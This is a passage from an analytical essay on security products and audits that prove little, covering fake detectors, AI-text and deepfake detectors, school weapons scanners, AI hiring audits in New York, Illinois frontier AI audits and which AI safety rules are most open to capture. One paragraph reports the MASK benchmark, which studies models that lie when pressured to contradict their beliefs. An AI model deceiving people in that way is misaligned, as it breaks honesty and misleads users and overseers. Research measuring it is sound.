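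Some security spending is worthwhile by this method. Stewart and Mueller found that strengthened cockpit doors were well worth the money. In *Risk and economic assessment of U.S. aviation security for passenger-borne bomb attacks* (2018), they estimated that bomb-sniffing dogs were too, but that air marshals and officers who watch for suspicious behavior, which together cost nearly $1.3 billion a year, were not. Many of the inputs were educated guesses. They turned phrases into probabilities, such as 25 percent for "probably not".

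In their later model, 18 layers of protection, including police work, other passengers and the chance that the bomb is a dud, together stop about 93 percent of bombing attempts. If checkpoints caught only 5 percent of bombers, close to the rate in the 2015 undercover tests, that figure would fall only to 90.6 percent. But the model mostly treats the layers as independent, and it leaves out the people whom a good checkpoint would have deterred.

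The same formula shows how a seller can exploit fear of AI. When the possible loss is a catastrophe, L is so large that almost any price looks reasonable, and the seller can talk about L without mentioning R. But if the product does nothing, R is zero and the product isn't worth buying, however large L is.

### When visible security works

Supporters of visible security say it deters attackers even when it misses a lot. In *TSA Not Detecting Weapons at Security Checkpoints*, Schneier (2015) repeats his earlier view that screeners don't have to catch every gun or bomb, because a terrorist who expects a 50 percent chance of arrest will probably look for another plan. But he called the 2015 result bad because a 4 percent chance of getting caught deters far fewer people.

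Deterrence depends on what attackers believe, so a fake security product can deter someone who cannot test it and has a lot to lose. A dummy camera may keep a teenager from shoplifting. Fakes work less well against an organized group that can try repeatedly and learn from each attempt, as bombers in Baghdad could. Attackers may also move to an unprotected target, which helps the buyer but not the public.

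The other defense is reassurance, which can save lives if people are too afraid. Driving is much more dangerous than flying, so a measure that gets nervous travelers back on airplanes could prevent road deaths. But Stewart and Mueller cite an estimate that the delays and intrusions of airport security cause 500 or more extra road deaths a year by leading people to drive instead. They also doubt that body scanners made travelers feel much safer.

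As with the hospital bracelets, reassurance does the most good when the danger is small and people keep taking other precautions. Neither condition held in Iraq, where bombs were common and checkpoint guards often used the ADE 651 instead of searching vehicles.

### Detectors of machine-written text

Teachers, editors and employers worry that people are passing off AI's writing as their own, and companies sell software that they say can detect it. One of them, Workado, advertised its detector as 98 percent accurate. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising in the United States, alleged that independent testing found the detector just 53 percent accurate on general-purpose text, and one of its officials said the product "did no better than a coin toss." The FTC announced a settlement with the company in April 2025.

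The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) alleges that the detector did poorly because its underlying model had learned to classify only academic writing, whereas Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing text. The analysis describes the 53 percent slightly differently, as the accuracy on machine-written text that wasn't academic. If so, comparing it to a coin toss may be unfair, because a coin toss would also mislabel half of human-written text, and the analysis doesn't report how often Workado's detector did. The 98 percent claim was badly wrong either way. The FTC's final order requires Workado to have good evidence for any accuracy claim and to notify customers, but it imposes no fine.

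A true accuracy figure can also mislead. A university might receive 10,000 essays, 500 of them written by AI, and use a detector that catches 90 percent of the AI essays and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by AI | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Written by students | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Total | 925 | 9,075 | 10,000 |

The detector flags 925 essays, and students wrote 475 of them. A flagged student is therefore slightly more likely to be innocent than guilty. Yet the detector classifies 9,475 essays correctly, so its seller could honestly advertise an accuracy of almost 95 percent. A program that approved every essay would be slightly more accurate, at exactly 95 percent.

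Honest students greatly outnumber cheats, so a small error rate on honest essays produces many false accusations. The proportion of false accusations depends on the share of cheats, which statisticians call the base rate. If AI had written half of the essays, the same detector would flag 4,750, and honest students would have written only 250 of them, about 5 percent. A university that expects little cheating needs a much lower rate of false alarms. If the detector flagged 0.5 percent of honest essays instead of 5 percent, about one in ten flagged students would be innocent in the original example. A flag might then justify a conversation with the student, but hardly an automatic punishment.

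AI-text detectors raise false alarms more often for some groups of writers than for others. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran 91 English essays by non-native speakers through seven detectors. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61 percent of the essays as AI-written. A university with many foreign students could have accused hundreds of innocent students by relying on such a tool.

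Some detectors have become much better. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago tested three commercial detectors and a free one. They used nearly 2,000 passages by people, including news articles, reviews and résumés, along with machine-written counterparts. The commercial detectors beat the free one, and the best, Pangram, almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or AI writing for human. The result disproves the common claim that nobody can detect AI writing, though it may not hold for newer AI models.

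The presence of some good detectors makes the market more like the one Akerlof described, in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones. A school may see one company advertise 98 percent accuracy and another advertise 99 percent, with no way to tell that only one figure comes from careful tests. OpenAI was unusually candid about a free detector it released in January 2023. It announced that the tool caught only 26 percent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human writing, and it withdrew the tool that July because of its low accuracy. A company that needed to sell its detector would have found it harder to publish those numbers.

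### Deepfake detectors

Real crimes give people reason to fear deepfakes, which are convincing fake images, recordings or videos of people. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to criminals after a video call in which the other participants were deepfakes of colleagues. Companies that hear such a story are likely to want software that detects fakes.

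Deepfake detectors have performed poorly in tests on real-world material. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), Nuria Chandra and colleagues collected videos, recordings and images in 52 languages that had circulated online in 2024. Leading free detectors scored 45 to 50 percent lower on this material than on older test sets, using a standard measure of accuracy on which guessing earns half the maximum score. Commercial detectors did better but still fell short of human forensic experts. Also in 2025, researchers at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, and Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea examined 16 leading detectors and found that none could reliably identify real-world deepfakes. One, trained on celebrities' faces, did much worse on people who weren't famous.

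Even a good detector would raise mostly false alarms at an ordinary company, because fraudulent calls are so rare. Suppose employees make 100,000 video calls a year and one is fraudulent. A detector that wrongly flags 1 percent of genuine calls would raise about 1,000 false alarms a year, and employees would soon learn to ignore them. A rule that someone must confirm every large payment by calling a known number would protect the money without anyone having to recognize a fake. Vendors have little reason to promote such a rule because it costs almost nothing.

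A news agency that checks a few suspicious videos a day is in a better position. A larger share of those videos is likely to be fake, and the agency can have an expert examine whatever the software flags.

### AI weapons scanners in schools

Evolv Technologies used AI as a selling point for its walk-through weapons scanners, which it sold to stadiums, hospitals and schools. Schools made up about half of its business. In a complaint filed in November 2024, the FTC alleged that Evolv had falsely claimed its scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items and cut labor costs by 70 percent compared with metal detectors. By then, more than 800 schools in 40 states had the scanners.

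In October 2022 an Evolv scanner at a school reportedly missed a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. The school raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate rose to 50 percent. At a school with 1,000 students, that could mean stopping about 500 unarmed students every morning. Evolv had advertised that its scanners would catch weapons and let people walk through without delays, but at that school the scanner couldn't do both.

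Evolv had also promoted a report by a university-based sports security center as the work of a "fully independent" third party. The complaint alleged that Evolv helped design the test and worked with the center to remove negative findings, according to *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024). A school looking for an outside test could have found this one and trusted Evolv's product more than it should have.

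Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing. Its interim chief executive told the BBC that the case concerned "past marketing language" and that the FTC had not challenged the technology's fundamental effectiveness. The settlement let some schools cancel their contracts, but it didn't make Evolv refund what they had already paid.

NYU's *Schools stick with Evolv after FTC action* reports that many customers stayed and said they were satisfied. In it, the computer scientist Rachel Greenstadt says the technology's gains are real, but "there's still a big gap between the promises and the ..." Customer loyalty is weak evidence that a credence good works, because buyers can't easily judge its quality even after using it. A superintendent who canceled would also have to explain the original purchase and what would replace it.

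A district in Rockford, Illinois, spent more than $2.5 million on scanners for five high schools. NBC Chicago reports that the scanners found five knives and repeatedly gave false alarms on laptops. That comes to about $500,000 per knife, but the figure doesn't account for any weapons that students stopped bringing to school, or for the knives that ordinary metal detectors would have found for less money. To learn what the scanners added, the district would have needed to compare them with metal detectors at similar schools.

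### Fraud, overclaiming and narrow products

McCormick's sales were fraudulent because he knew his device didn't work. A former associate told the BBC that when he confronted McCormick about this, McCormick replied that the device did what it was designed to do: "It makes money." The FTC didn't need that kind of evidence in its cases because, under American law, an advertising claim can be deceptive if the company lacked good grounds for it, whatever the company believed.

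An honest company can easily overclaim. Its engineers test a deepfake detector on the kind of fakes they used to build it, get an excellent score and advertise it. They may be surprised when the detector fails on fakes from the internet. Evolv is harder to classify. Its scanners do find weapons, but the FTC alleged that the company helped remove bad results from a report. If so, it had at least some idea that its claims went too far.

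Other products work well under narrow conditions but cause harm when they are sold or used more widely. Workado's detector might have worked adequately for a professor, and the detector trained on celebrities could still help a newspaper check a video of a president. Banning such products would prevent these uses, while a label stating what the developer tested them on would let buyers avoid most of the harm.

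Buyers can often protect themselves by testing a product, even if they don't know whether the seller believed it worked. A university can run a few hundred essays from before 2020, when hardly any student could have used AI to write one, through a text detector and count how many it flags. A school district can have someone other than the vendor carry test weapons through a scanner at the sensitivity it plans to use every day. It can also write the contract so that the vendor gets paid only if the scanner passes.

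Akerlof noted that guarantees can help fix a market for lemons, since they cost the seller of a bad product more than the seller of a good one. McCormick refused to submit his devices to independent tests, so a buyer who insisted on one could have rejected them without knowing any physics. Small buyers who can't run their own tests must rely on someone else's report or certificate, which helps only if the vendor could not edit it.

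## Audits and certificates that prove little

A government that can't test AI models has to trust someone else's certificate, much like a school that can't test its own scanners. The certificate's value depends on the audit behind it. Someone writes the standard, picks and pays the auditor, controls the evidence, and decides what to publish and whether to act on a failure. At any of these steps, even if nobody lies, a duty to be safe can turn into a duty to produce documents.

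The sociologist Lauren Edelman called this symbolic compliance in *Working Law* (2016). She studied how American employers responded to civil rights laws. The laws banned discrimination but didn't specify what employers had to do to prevent it. Personnel managers and lawyers filled the gap with written policies, training and complaint procedures. Judges saw these so often that they began to accept them as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), an article about Edelman's book, describes workplace policies that look like a ban on discrimination but "do little to change discrimination on the ground."

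In 1998, for example, the Supreme Court gave employers a defense against some harassment suits if they had taken reasonable care to prevent harassment and the victim had unreasonably failed to use the complaint procedure. That is fair when the procedure is good, but a worker who kept quiet because she expected to be punished for complaining could lose her case to an employer that had a written procedure and seldom followed it.

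Symbolic compliance is most likely when a law is vague, its results are hard to measure, and the specialists who interpret it work for the companies it regulates. AI safety laws tend to meet all three conditions. Compliance vendors, which sell audits, certificates or software for showing that rules are met, also have a reason to exaggerate the legal risk of going without their product.

### What the standard measures

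The best-known certificate for AI companies is ISO 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. It requires a company to put people in charge of AI risks, assess those risks, keep records and correct problems. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had earned the certificate, and Microsoft and Google hold it for some of their products.

The certificate covers how a company manages AI, not whether a particular model is safe. The company chooses which products to include and which of the standard's listed controls apply, though it must justify each control it leaves out. It also hires and pays the certifier. In principle, a company could document that its model gives some help with biological weapons, accept the risk under its own criteria, and keep its certificate.

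Management standards can still do some good. In 2005 Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash reported that American plants certified under ISO 14001, a similar standard for environmental management, had reduced their toxic emissions more than other plants. They could compare the plants because the government collects emissions data from each one. No comparable record exists of the harm caused by each AI company's models, so nobody can yet tell whether ISO 42001 has a similar effect.

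Safety benchmarks test the models themselves, but they may measure general capability rather than safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues scored many models' capability by combining their results on ordinary tests, such as mathematics and general knowledge. They then compared each safety benchmark's ranking of the models with the ranking by capability. A correlation of 1 would mean the rankings were identical, and 0 would mean they were unrelated. The correlation was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Several other well-known safety benchmarks also tracked capability closely.

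This lets a developer present ordinary progress as progress on safety. Suppose its old model scores 60 on such a benchmark and its new, larger model scores 80. If the larger model would have scored 78 without any safety work, that work added 2 points, but the developer can advertise a gain of 20.

A customer who wants true answers benefits from all 20 points, whatever caused them. The score is misleading only when people use it as evidence that the developer made a special effort or that safety is keeping up with capability. Safety is not keeping up on some dangers, since more capable models also tend to know more that could help someone build a weapon.

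In 2025, Ren and another group of colleagues built a better test of honesty, called MASK. It first establishes what a model believes by asking neutral questions, then pressures the model to say something else, so a model that is merely mistaken doesn't count as lying. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. A low correlation with capability isn't enough to make a benchmark good, though, because a benchmark that measured nothing would also have one.

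### Who picks and pays the auditor

The strongest evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. But a plant typically paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

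Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. They took 473 plants and randomly moved about half of them to the new system, which changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
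- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit, often just below it. The new system cut these false reports by 80 percent, to roughly 6 percent of audits. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at the plants in the new one, so the improvement came from better incentives rather than more honest auditors.

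Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread among plants. The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because only they faced the regulator's harshest penalties, such as closure or loss of electricity. Without that threat, accurate reports might have reduced pollution very little.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another. If nobody repeated the readings, an auditor could take the higher pay without reporting accurately, and an auditor the plant could replace would still benefit from being known as lenient. AI audits may also be harder to fix this way, because AI testers may disagree about what to measure, while engineers can measure the same pollutant with the same equipment.

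Credit ratings before 2008 repeated the old Gujarat arrangement on a much larger scale. Banks bundled home loans into securities and paid agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's to rate them. Financial rules used these ratings to limit what many institutions could hold, so a high rating was valuable to the bank even if investors doubted it. The bank could also approach several agencies and choose the most generous. Congress's commission on the crisis found that agencies eventually downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities that Moody's had given its top rating in 2006.

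The fees weren't the only cause. The agencies also underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide, as did many investors who earned no rating fees. But Duflo and colleagues cite two studies suggesting that the fees did affect ratings. In one, an agency's internal surveillance team judged complex securities more accurately than the team closer to the business side, and the gap between their assessments predicted later downgrades. The other compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. Their ratings differed more when the first agency had more business at stake.

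In 2010 the Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to complex securities, much as the researchers in Gujarat assigned auditors. The final Dodd-Frank law required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea first, and the commission never adopted it. Gujarat adopted random assignment for its environmental audits in 2015.

### The allegations against Delve

Large companies often won't buy software from a startup that lacks a SOC 2 report, in which an outside accountant gives an opinion on the seller's security controls. Delve, a startup valued at $300 million, promised to help customers get these reports quickly, along with certificates under ISO 27001, an information security standard. Neither provides much evidence of how an AI model behaves, but AI startups need them to win customers.

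In March 2026 an anonymous writer, DeepDelver, alleged in *Delve* (2026) that the compliance vendor Delve faked evidence and wrote its auditors' conclusions for them. DeepDelver claimed that the auditors were Indian firms that operated through American shell companies and approved whatever they received. *The Delve Scandal*, a blog post by Captain Compliance, another compliance vendor, traces the accusations to a leaked spreadsheet with links to hundreds of draft reports. DevelopmentCorporate's *The Delve Whistleblower Files* adds that a Delve employee gave DeepDelver internal screenshots and videos on March 28.

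According to Infinity Compliance, Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, denied the allegations and called them "falsified" and "AI-generated." *The Delve Scandal*, in Inc., reports that the company attributed the similarities between reports to standard industry templates.

The events that don't depend on DeepDelver's word prove much less. Some customers announced that they were moving to other vendors. Inc. names the AI startup Lovable as one of them, but Infinity Compliance reports that Lovable said it wasn't a Delve customer. Captain Compliance says that Delve also left Y Combinator, the startup program that had backed it. Customers and backers may leave because they believe an accusation or because they want to avoid the publicity. *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (Chio, 2026) still described the claims as allegations on May 21. None of these accounts cites a finding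 by a court or regulator that Delve faked anything.

An investigator could test the company's explanation by picking reports at random and asking each customer for the records behind them. Honest reports on two companies may describe the same standard in the same words, but they shouldn't contain identical test results for different computer systems, or a conclusion the auditor reached before seeing any evidence.

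Delve's competitors gain from the affair whether or not the allegations are true. In its investment research piece *$300M/year SOC 2 for AI*, Sacra expects the affair to help the established vendor Vanta, partly because Delve's customers will need new certifications. Sacra also expects AI governance to be Vanta's next big market. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that Delve's customers could be liable for relying on flawed certificates.

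### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City provides better evidence on AI audits because summaries of them are public. Since July 2023, the city's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent audit for race and sex bias every year and post a summary online.

The audit compares how often the tool favors each group. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 40 divided by 50, or 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio far below 0.8 and keep using the tool without breaking that law.

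The rules also let the auditor decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as Cen and Alur point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). The data often belongs to the vendor of the hiring tool, and the law does not require the vendor to hand it over. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 experts and practitioners. One auditor said a dishonest colleague could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results." Another described a client that had no data on applicants' sex and assumed that half were women.

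In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. Some used applicant scores from a random number generator, which the rules allow as "test data" if an employer lacks enough real data. Random scores put about half of every group above the median, so the impact ratio is close to 1 regardless of how the tool treats real people.

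A more common problem, found in 83 percent of the audits, was missing data on some applicants' race or sex. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, for a perfect ratio of 1. If the tool also rejected 100 women who didn't state their sex, the true ratio is only 0.5. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70 percent of the ratios could fall below 0.8 under extreme assumptions like these. The figure dropped to 28 percent if they assumed that applicants with missing data had the same mix of race and sex as the others. Yet one auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked this information for most applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

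### Why a missing audit may not be a violation

Most employers have published nothing. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues describe how 155 students searched for audits from 391 employers in the fall of 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found audits from 18 employers and the required notices to job seekers from 13.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use automated tools, and 124 of the 391 had no New York job openings at the time. The law also covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use identical software when only one needs an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and 23 of the 26 that answered a follow-up survey said it didn't.

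Other employers may not have known about the law, may have been waiting for an auditor, or may have posted the audit where the students didn't look. Some may have seen the results and hidden them. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance," because outsiders who find no audit can't tell whether the employer has violated the law.

An employer with bad audit results has good reason to hide them. The city can fine it up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but a published ratio below 0.8 could help rejected applicants win a much more expensive lawsuit. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

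This may be why only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits that Wright and colleagues examined were below 0.8, although audit workers told researchers that many tools, and perhaps most, violate that standard. In the larger collection by Gerchick and colleagues, 53 percent of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two results are compatible because each audit contains many ratios. We can't tell from either collection how biased the tools without published audits are.

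### Who acts on a failure

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies mainly on complaints to enforce the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement and called the system ineffective. The comptroller's staff had called the city's hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

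The department had also checked 32 companies that had published audits, and it found one problem. The comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Neither check covered employers that had posted no audit.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do more. It accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it refused to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violators without complaints. Job seekers usually don't know what software an employer used to screen them or how much weight it gave the results, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence that employers obey the law.

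Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but Timko and Schmidt report that the department has this power and rarely uses it. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which produced about a fifth of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected and would gain customers from stricter enforcement. Their account of the comptroller's main findings matches DLA Piper's, but law firms that advise worried employers also stand to gain from stricter enforcement.

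Connecticut will instead require employers to disclose their use of hiring tools from October 2027, without requiring audits (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). Courts hearing discrimination cases may consider whether an employer tested for bias. This rewards careful testing, but it could also lead to the deference that Edelman described. A judge who saw only that a tool had "passed" might give the employer credit for a test on random numbers.

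### What Illinois will require from 2028

Illinois will be the first state to require audits of frontier AI developers, under a law Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 7, 2026. The audits begin in January 2028. Only frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year will need one, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Cooley (2026) sees the law as a shift from asking companies to document how they manage risks to asking them to show that their safeguards work as intended.

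Illinois's frontier AI law avoids some of New York's mistakes. A developer can't escape it by claiming that people give its model little weight. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the law has detailed requirements for auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of reports. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) also lists rules on access and record-keeping.

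Under Illinois's frontier AI law, the developer hires the auditor, who checks whether the developer meets the law's requirements for its safety framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The developer also writes the framework. An auditor can catch a developer that promises to test whether every new model could help with biological weapons and then skips a test, which outsiders seldom can today. But if the framework promises only an easy test, a clean audit may show little more than that the developer ran it.

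An Illinois legislator complained in committee that nothing in the bill would stop his "next-door neighbor" from working as an auditor, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Amendments then clarified who qualifies, but the technology industry group TechNet still objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. That worry is reasonable, but it could also justify postponing audits indefinitely, since standards may not develop until somebody has to use them.

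The amendments also moved the effective deadline from 2027 to 2028. Anthropic, the state's emergency management agency, the advocacy group Secure AI and Senate Republicans were among those who proposed changes. Anthropic therefore helped shape a law whose audits it will have to pass, although its advice may also have made the audits more workable.

Illinois could borrow more from Gujarat. Only a few developers are large enough to need an audit, so an auditor that lost one client might lose a large part of its income. The state could collect a fee from each developer, assign the auditors itself, and pay a university or another lab to repeat some of the auditors' tests. Any federal law that required audits of AI models could do the same.

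### Age verification vendors and their lobby

Firms that sell certificates or checks have a reason to lobby for laws that require them. Companies that check internet users' ages do this openly. Twenty-five US states now have some form of age verification law, and many of these laws target pornography sites. The industry's trade body, the Age Verification Providers Association, set up an American division to "raise the profile of online age assurance with state and federal lawmakers," according to Next TV's *Online Age Verification Gets New U.S. Champion*.

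The Age Verification Providers Association (2024) told the Supreme Court that its members' systems were readily available in Texas and complied with the state's law, which the Court upheld the following June. Its director, Iain Corby (2025), explained the technology to North Dakota legislators. In March 2026, the association wrote to the House committee considering federal mandates (*Privacy, Security, and First Amendment Concerns Regarding Proposed Age Verification Mandates*, 2026). It has urged Britain's data protection regulator to enforce the rules against all pornography sites at once (Biometric Update's *UK age verification sector urges ICO not to follow European porn regulation*).

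This shows that vendors try to influence the laws, not that they caused them. Louisiana started the wave of laws in 2022 with a bill from Laurie Schlegel, a legislator who wanted to keep children away from pornography. Many supporters of such laws have nothing to sell. This is close to a pure case of Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists, although the vendors' trade body calls itself politically neutral (Corby, 2026).

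Legislators also need some of the vendors' information to draft laws. Corby explained that software that estimates age from a face can't tell whether someone has just turned 18, but can safely clear most people who look over 23. This information also encourages legislators to accept more of the products that the association's members sell. Corby added that vendors always delete personal data immediately unless the law requires otherwise. Users can't check this, so they have to rely on another audit.

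Once a law passes, vendors can gain further influence by explaining what it means. Most of the state laws require only "commercially reasonable" technology. Bloomberg Law's *Vague Age Verification Laws Fuel Surge in ID Tech Vendors* (2026) reports that vendors have become "de facto guides" for companies trying to comply. Edelman's personnel managers had a similar role.

Age-verification laws may protect children less than the vendors' sales suggest. In 2025 David Lang and colleagues studied Google searches in states that had adopted them. Searches for the largest site that complied fell by about half, while searches for a large site that didn't comply rose by about half. Searches for VPNs, which can hide a user's location, rose by about a quarter. The study couldn't separate children from adults, so the laws may still have protected some children. Enforcing the laws against every site, as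 the vendors want, would address part of the problem and also bring the vendors many more customers.

Some firms that audit AI also support the rules that create their market. Groves and colleagues found that audit firms had told New York City that hiring tools needed independent audits. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) advises other cities and states on writing similar laws. Both authors work for Eticas, which developed software for complying with New York's law. They criticize that law's weaknesses from experience, and a stricter law could also bring Eticas more work.

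In New York, however, a lobby for large employers, whose members include IBM and Citi, tried in 2022 to remove the audit requirement entirely, according to Vice's *Business Lobby Tries to Weaken Law Regulating Bias in Hiring Algorithms*. The requirement survived, but lobbying by employers and tool vendors narrowed the law until most companies considered their tools exempt. The pornography sites that had to pay for age checks had far fewer political allies than New York's employers. The largest AI developers are much richer than the firms that would audit them, so they are more likely to end up with audits that are too weak than with audits they don't need.

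## Which AI safety proposals are most open to capture

Companies can turn some kinds of AI safety rules to their advantage more easily than others, but the philosopher Thomas Metcalf argues in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), published in *AI & Society*, that AI safety as a whole has "enormous potential" for capture. Dickinson (2026) relays three of his reasons in *Law Proofing the Future*: the technology changes quickly, companies know much more about it than regulators do, and a few companies control most of the resources.

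Because AI changes fast, officials must keep revising its rules, and each revision gives lobbyists another chance to influence them. Officials also have to ask the companies for help, and the richest companies can send the most experts. Other industries share some of these features, but few combine them all.

Metcalf describes capture as the powerful using regulations "to unjustly enrich themselves." That description fits rules that keep rivals out better than it fits lobbying that weakens rules. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared the lobbying more. A fair comparison of proposals has to consider both kinds of capture.

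### Six things to check

A company has much more to gain from lobbying an official who must decide what counts as an unreasonable risk than from lobbying one who only checks whether a form arrived on time. Discretion can also hurt companies. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) warns that a powerful AI regulator could retaliate against developers that fall out of political favor, or use safety reports to spy on what their models can do.

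It also matters who writes the standard, because a developer that writes its own will rarely include a test it expects to fail. Who pays the verifier matters for a similar reason. In Gujarat, polluting plants picked and paid their own auditors, who often reported false readings.

Compliance costs that fall hardest on small firms, such as the cost of toy testing, can protect large firms from competition. A rule that can keep a product off the market protects them more directly, so incumbents have more reason to try to control it than to control a rule that only leads to fines.

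Finally, outsiders need to be able to see whether the rule works. A captured rule can last for decades if only the companies and the regulator know what it achieves.

### Seven proposals compared

The table gives each proposal 0, 1 or 2 points on each criterion, and more points mean the proposal is more open to capture. The scores are based on the assumption that licensing would resemble Altman's plan, the industry-funded body would resemble Hassabis's, and mandatory audits would resemble those in the Illinois law.

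| Proposal | Discretion | Who writes the standard | Who pays the verifier | Burden on small firms | Power to bar entry | What outsiders can't see | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 2: officials judge what is too dangerous | 1: officials, with developers' help | 1: taxpayers or applicants | 2: delay hurts firms with one product | 2: no license, no release | 1: details of dangerous tests | 9 |
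| Industry-funded standards body | 2: the body picks tests and cutoffs | 2: experts close to its members | 2: the developers it tests | 1: fees can follow revenue, but testing work can't | 1: only once tests are mandatory | 1: some tests and results | 9 |
| Limits on open-weight models | 1: less if the cutoff is a number | 1: officials, with closed developers' help | 1: taxpayers or the developer | 2: many open developers earn little | 2: removes free competitors | 1: harm from models never released | 8 |
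| Mandatory audits | 1: the auditor judges compliance | 2: the developer writes its framework | 2: the developer | 1: fixed cost, but small firms are exempt | 0: a bad audit doesn't stop a release | 1: the evidence behind the report | 7 |
| Published frameworks and incident reports | 0: mostly publishing and meeting deadlines | 2: the developer | 1: no outside verifier required | 0: cheap, with most duties on large firms | 0: no approval needed | 1: individual incident reports | 4 |
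| Liability and insurance | 1: juries judge reasonable care | 0: courts, case by case | 0: an insurer, which pays for its mistakes | 1: small firms may pay more for coverage | 1: only if insurance is compulsory | 1: private settlements | 4 |
| Federal preemption | 1: courts decide which state laws survive | 2: one Congress to lobby instead of 50 states | Depends on the federal law | 0: a single rulebook helps small firms | 0: none by itself | 1: state laws never passed | None |

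These scores are reasoned judgments, not measurements, and proposals with the same total can pose different dangers. Licensing gets most of its points for features that help a company shut out rivals. The industry-funded body gets more of its points for who writes the standard and who pays, which make it likely to go easy on its members.

The weights are also debatable. Doubling the weight of the power to bar entry would put licensing alone at the top, with a score of 11. If who pays counted double instead, the industry-funded body would be alone at the top, also with 11, and audits would tie with open-weight limits. Published frameworks and liability stay at the bottom either way.

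A critic could reasonably change several of these scores. If the industry body's tests became mandatory, its score would rise to 10, above that of licensing. Published frameworks might deserve 2 points instead of 1 for verification, because having no verifier can be worse than having one the developer pays. Liability could gain 2 points if insurance were compulsory and only two or three insurers offered it.

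Federal preemption is the hardest proposal to score because its effect depends on what replaces the state laws. Congress may be harder to capture than a small state's legislature because more people watch it.

A high score means that a proposal needs more protection against capture. It doesn't mean that the proposal would do more harm than good.

### The disclosure laws in California and New York

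Two states have adopted one of the lowest-scoring options. California's *SB 53* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which amendments made similar to California's law, takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Both laws apply to any "frontier developer" that has trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, including later fine-tuning. At the chip prices used earlier, that would cost roughly $140 million. A "large frontier developer" is one that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The revenue of parent companies and subsidiaries counts, so a rich company can't avoid this category by training its models in a small subsidiary.

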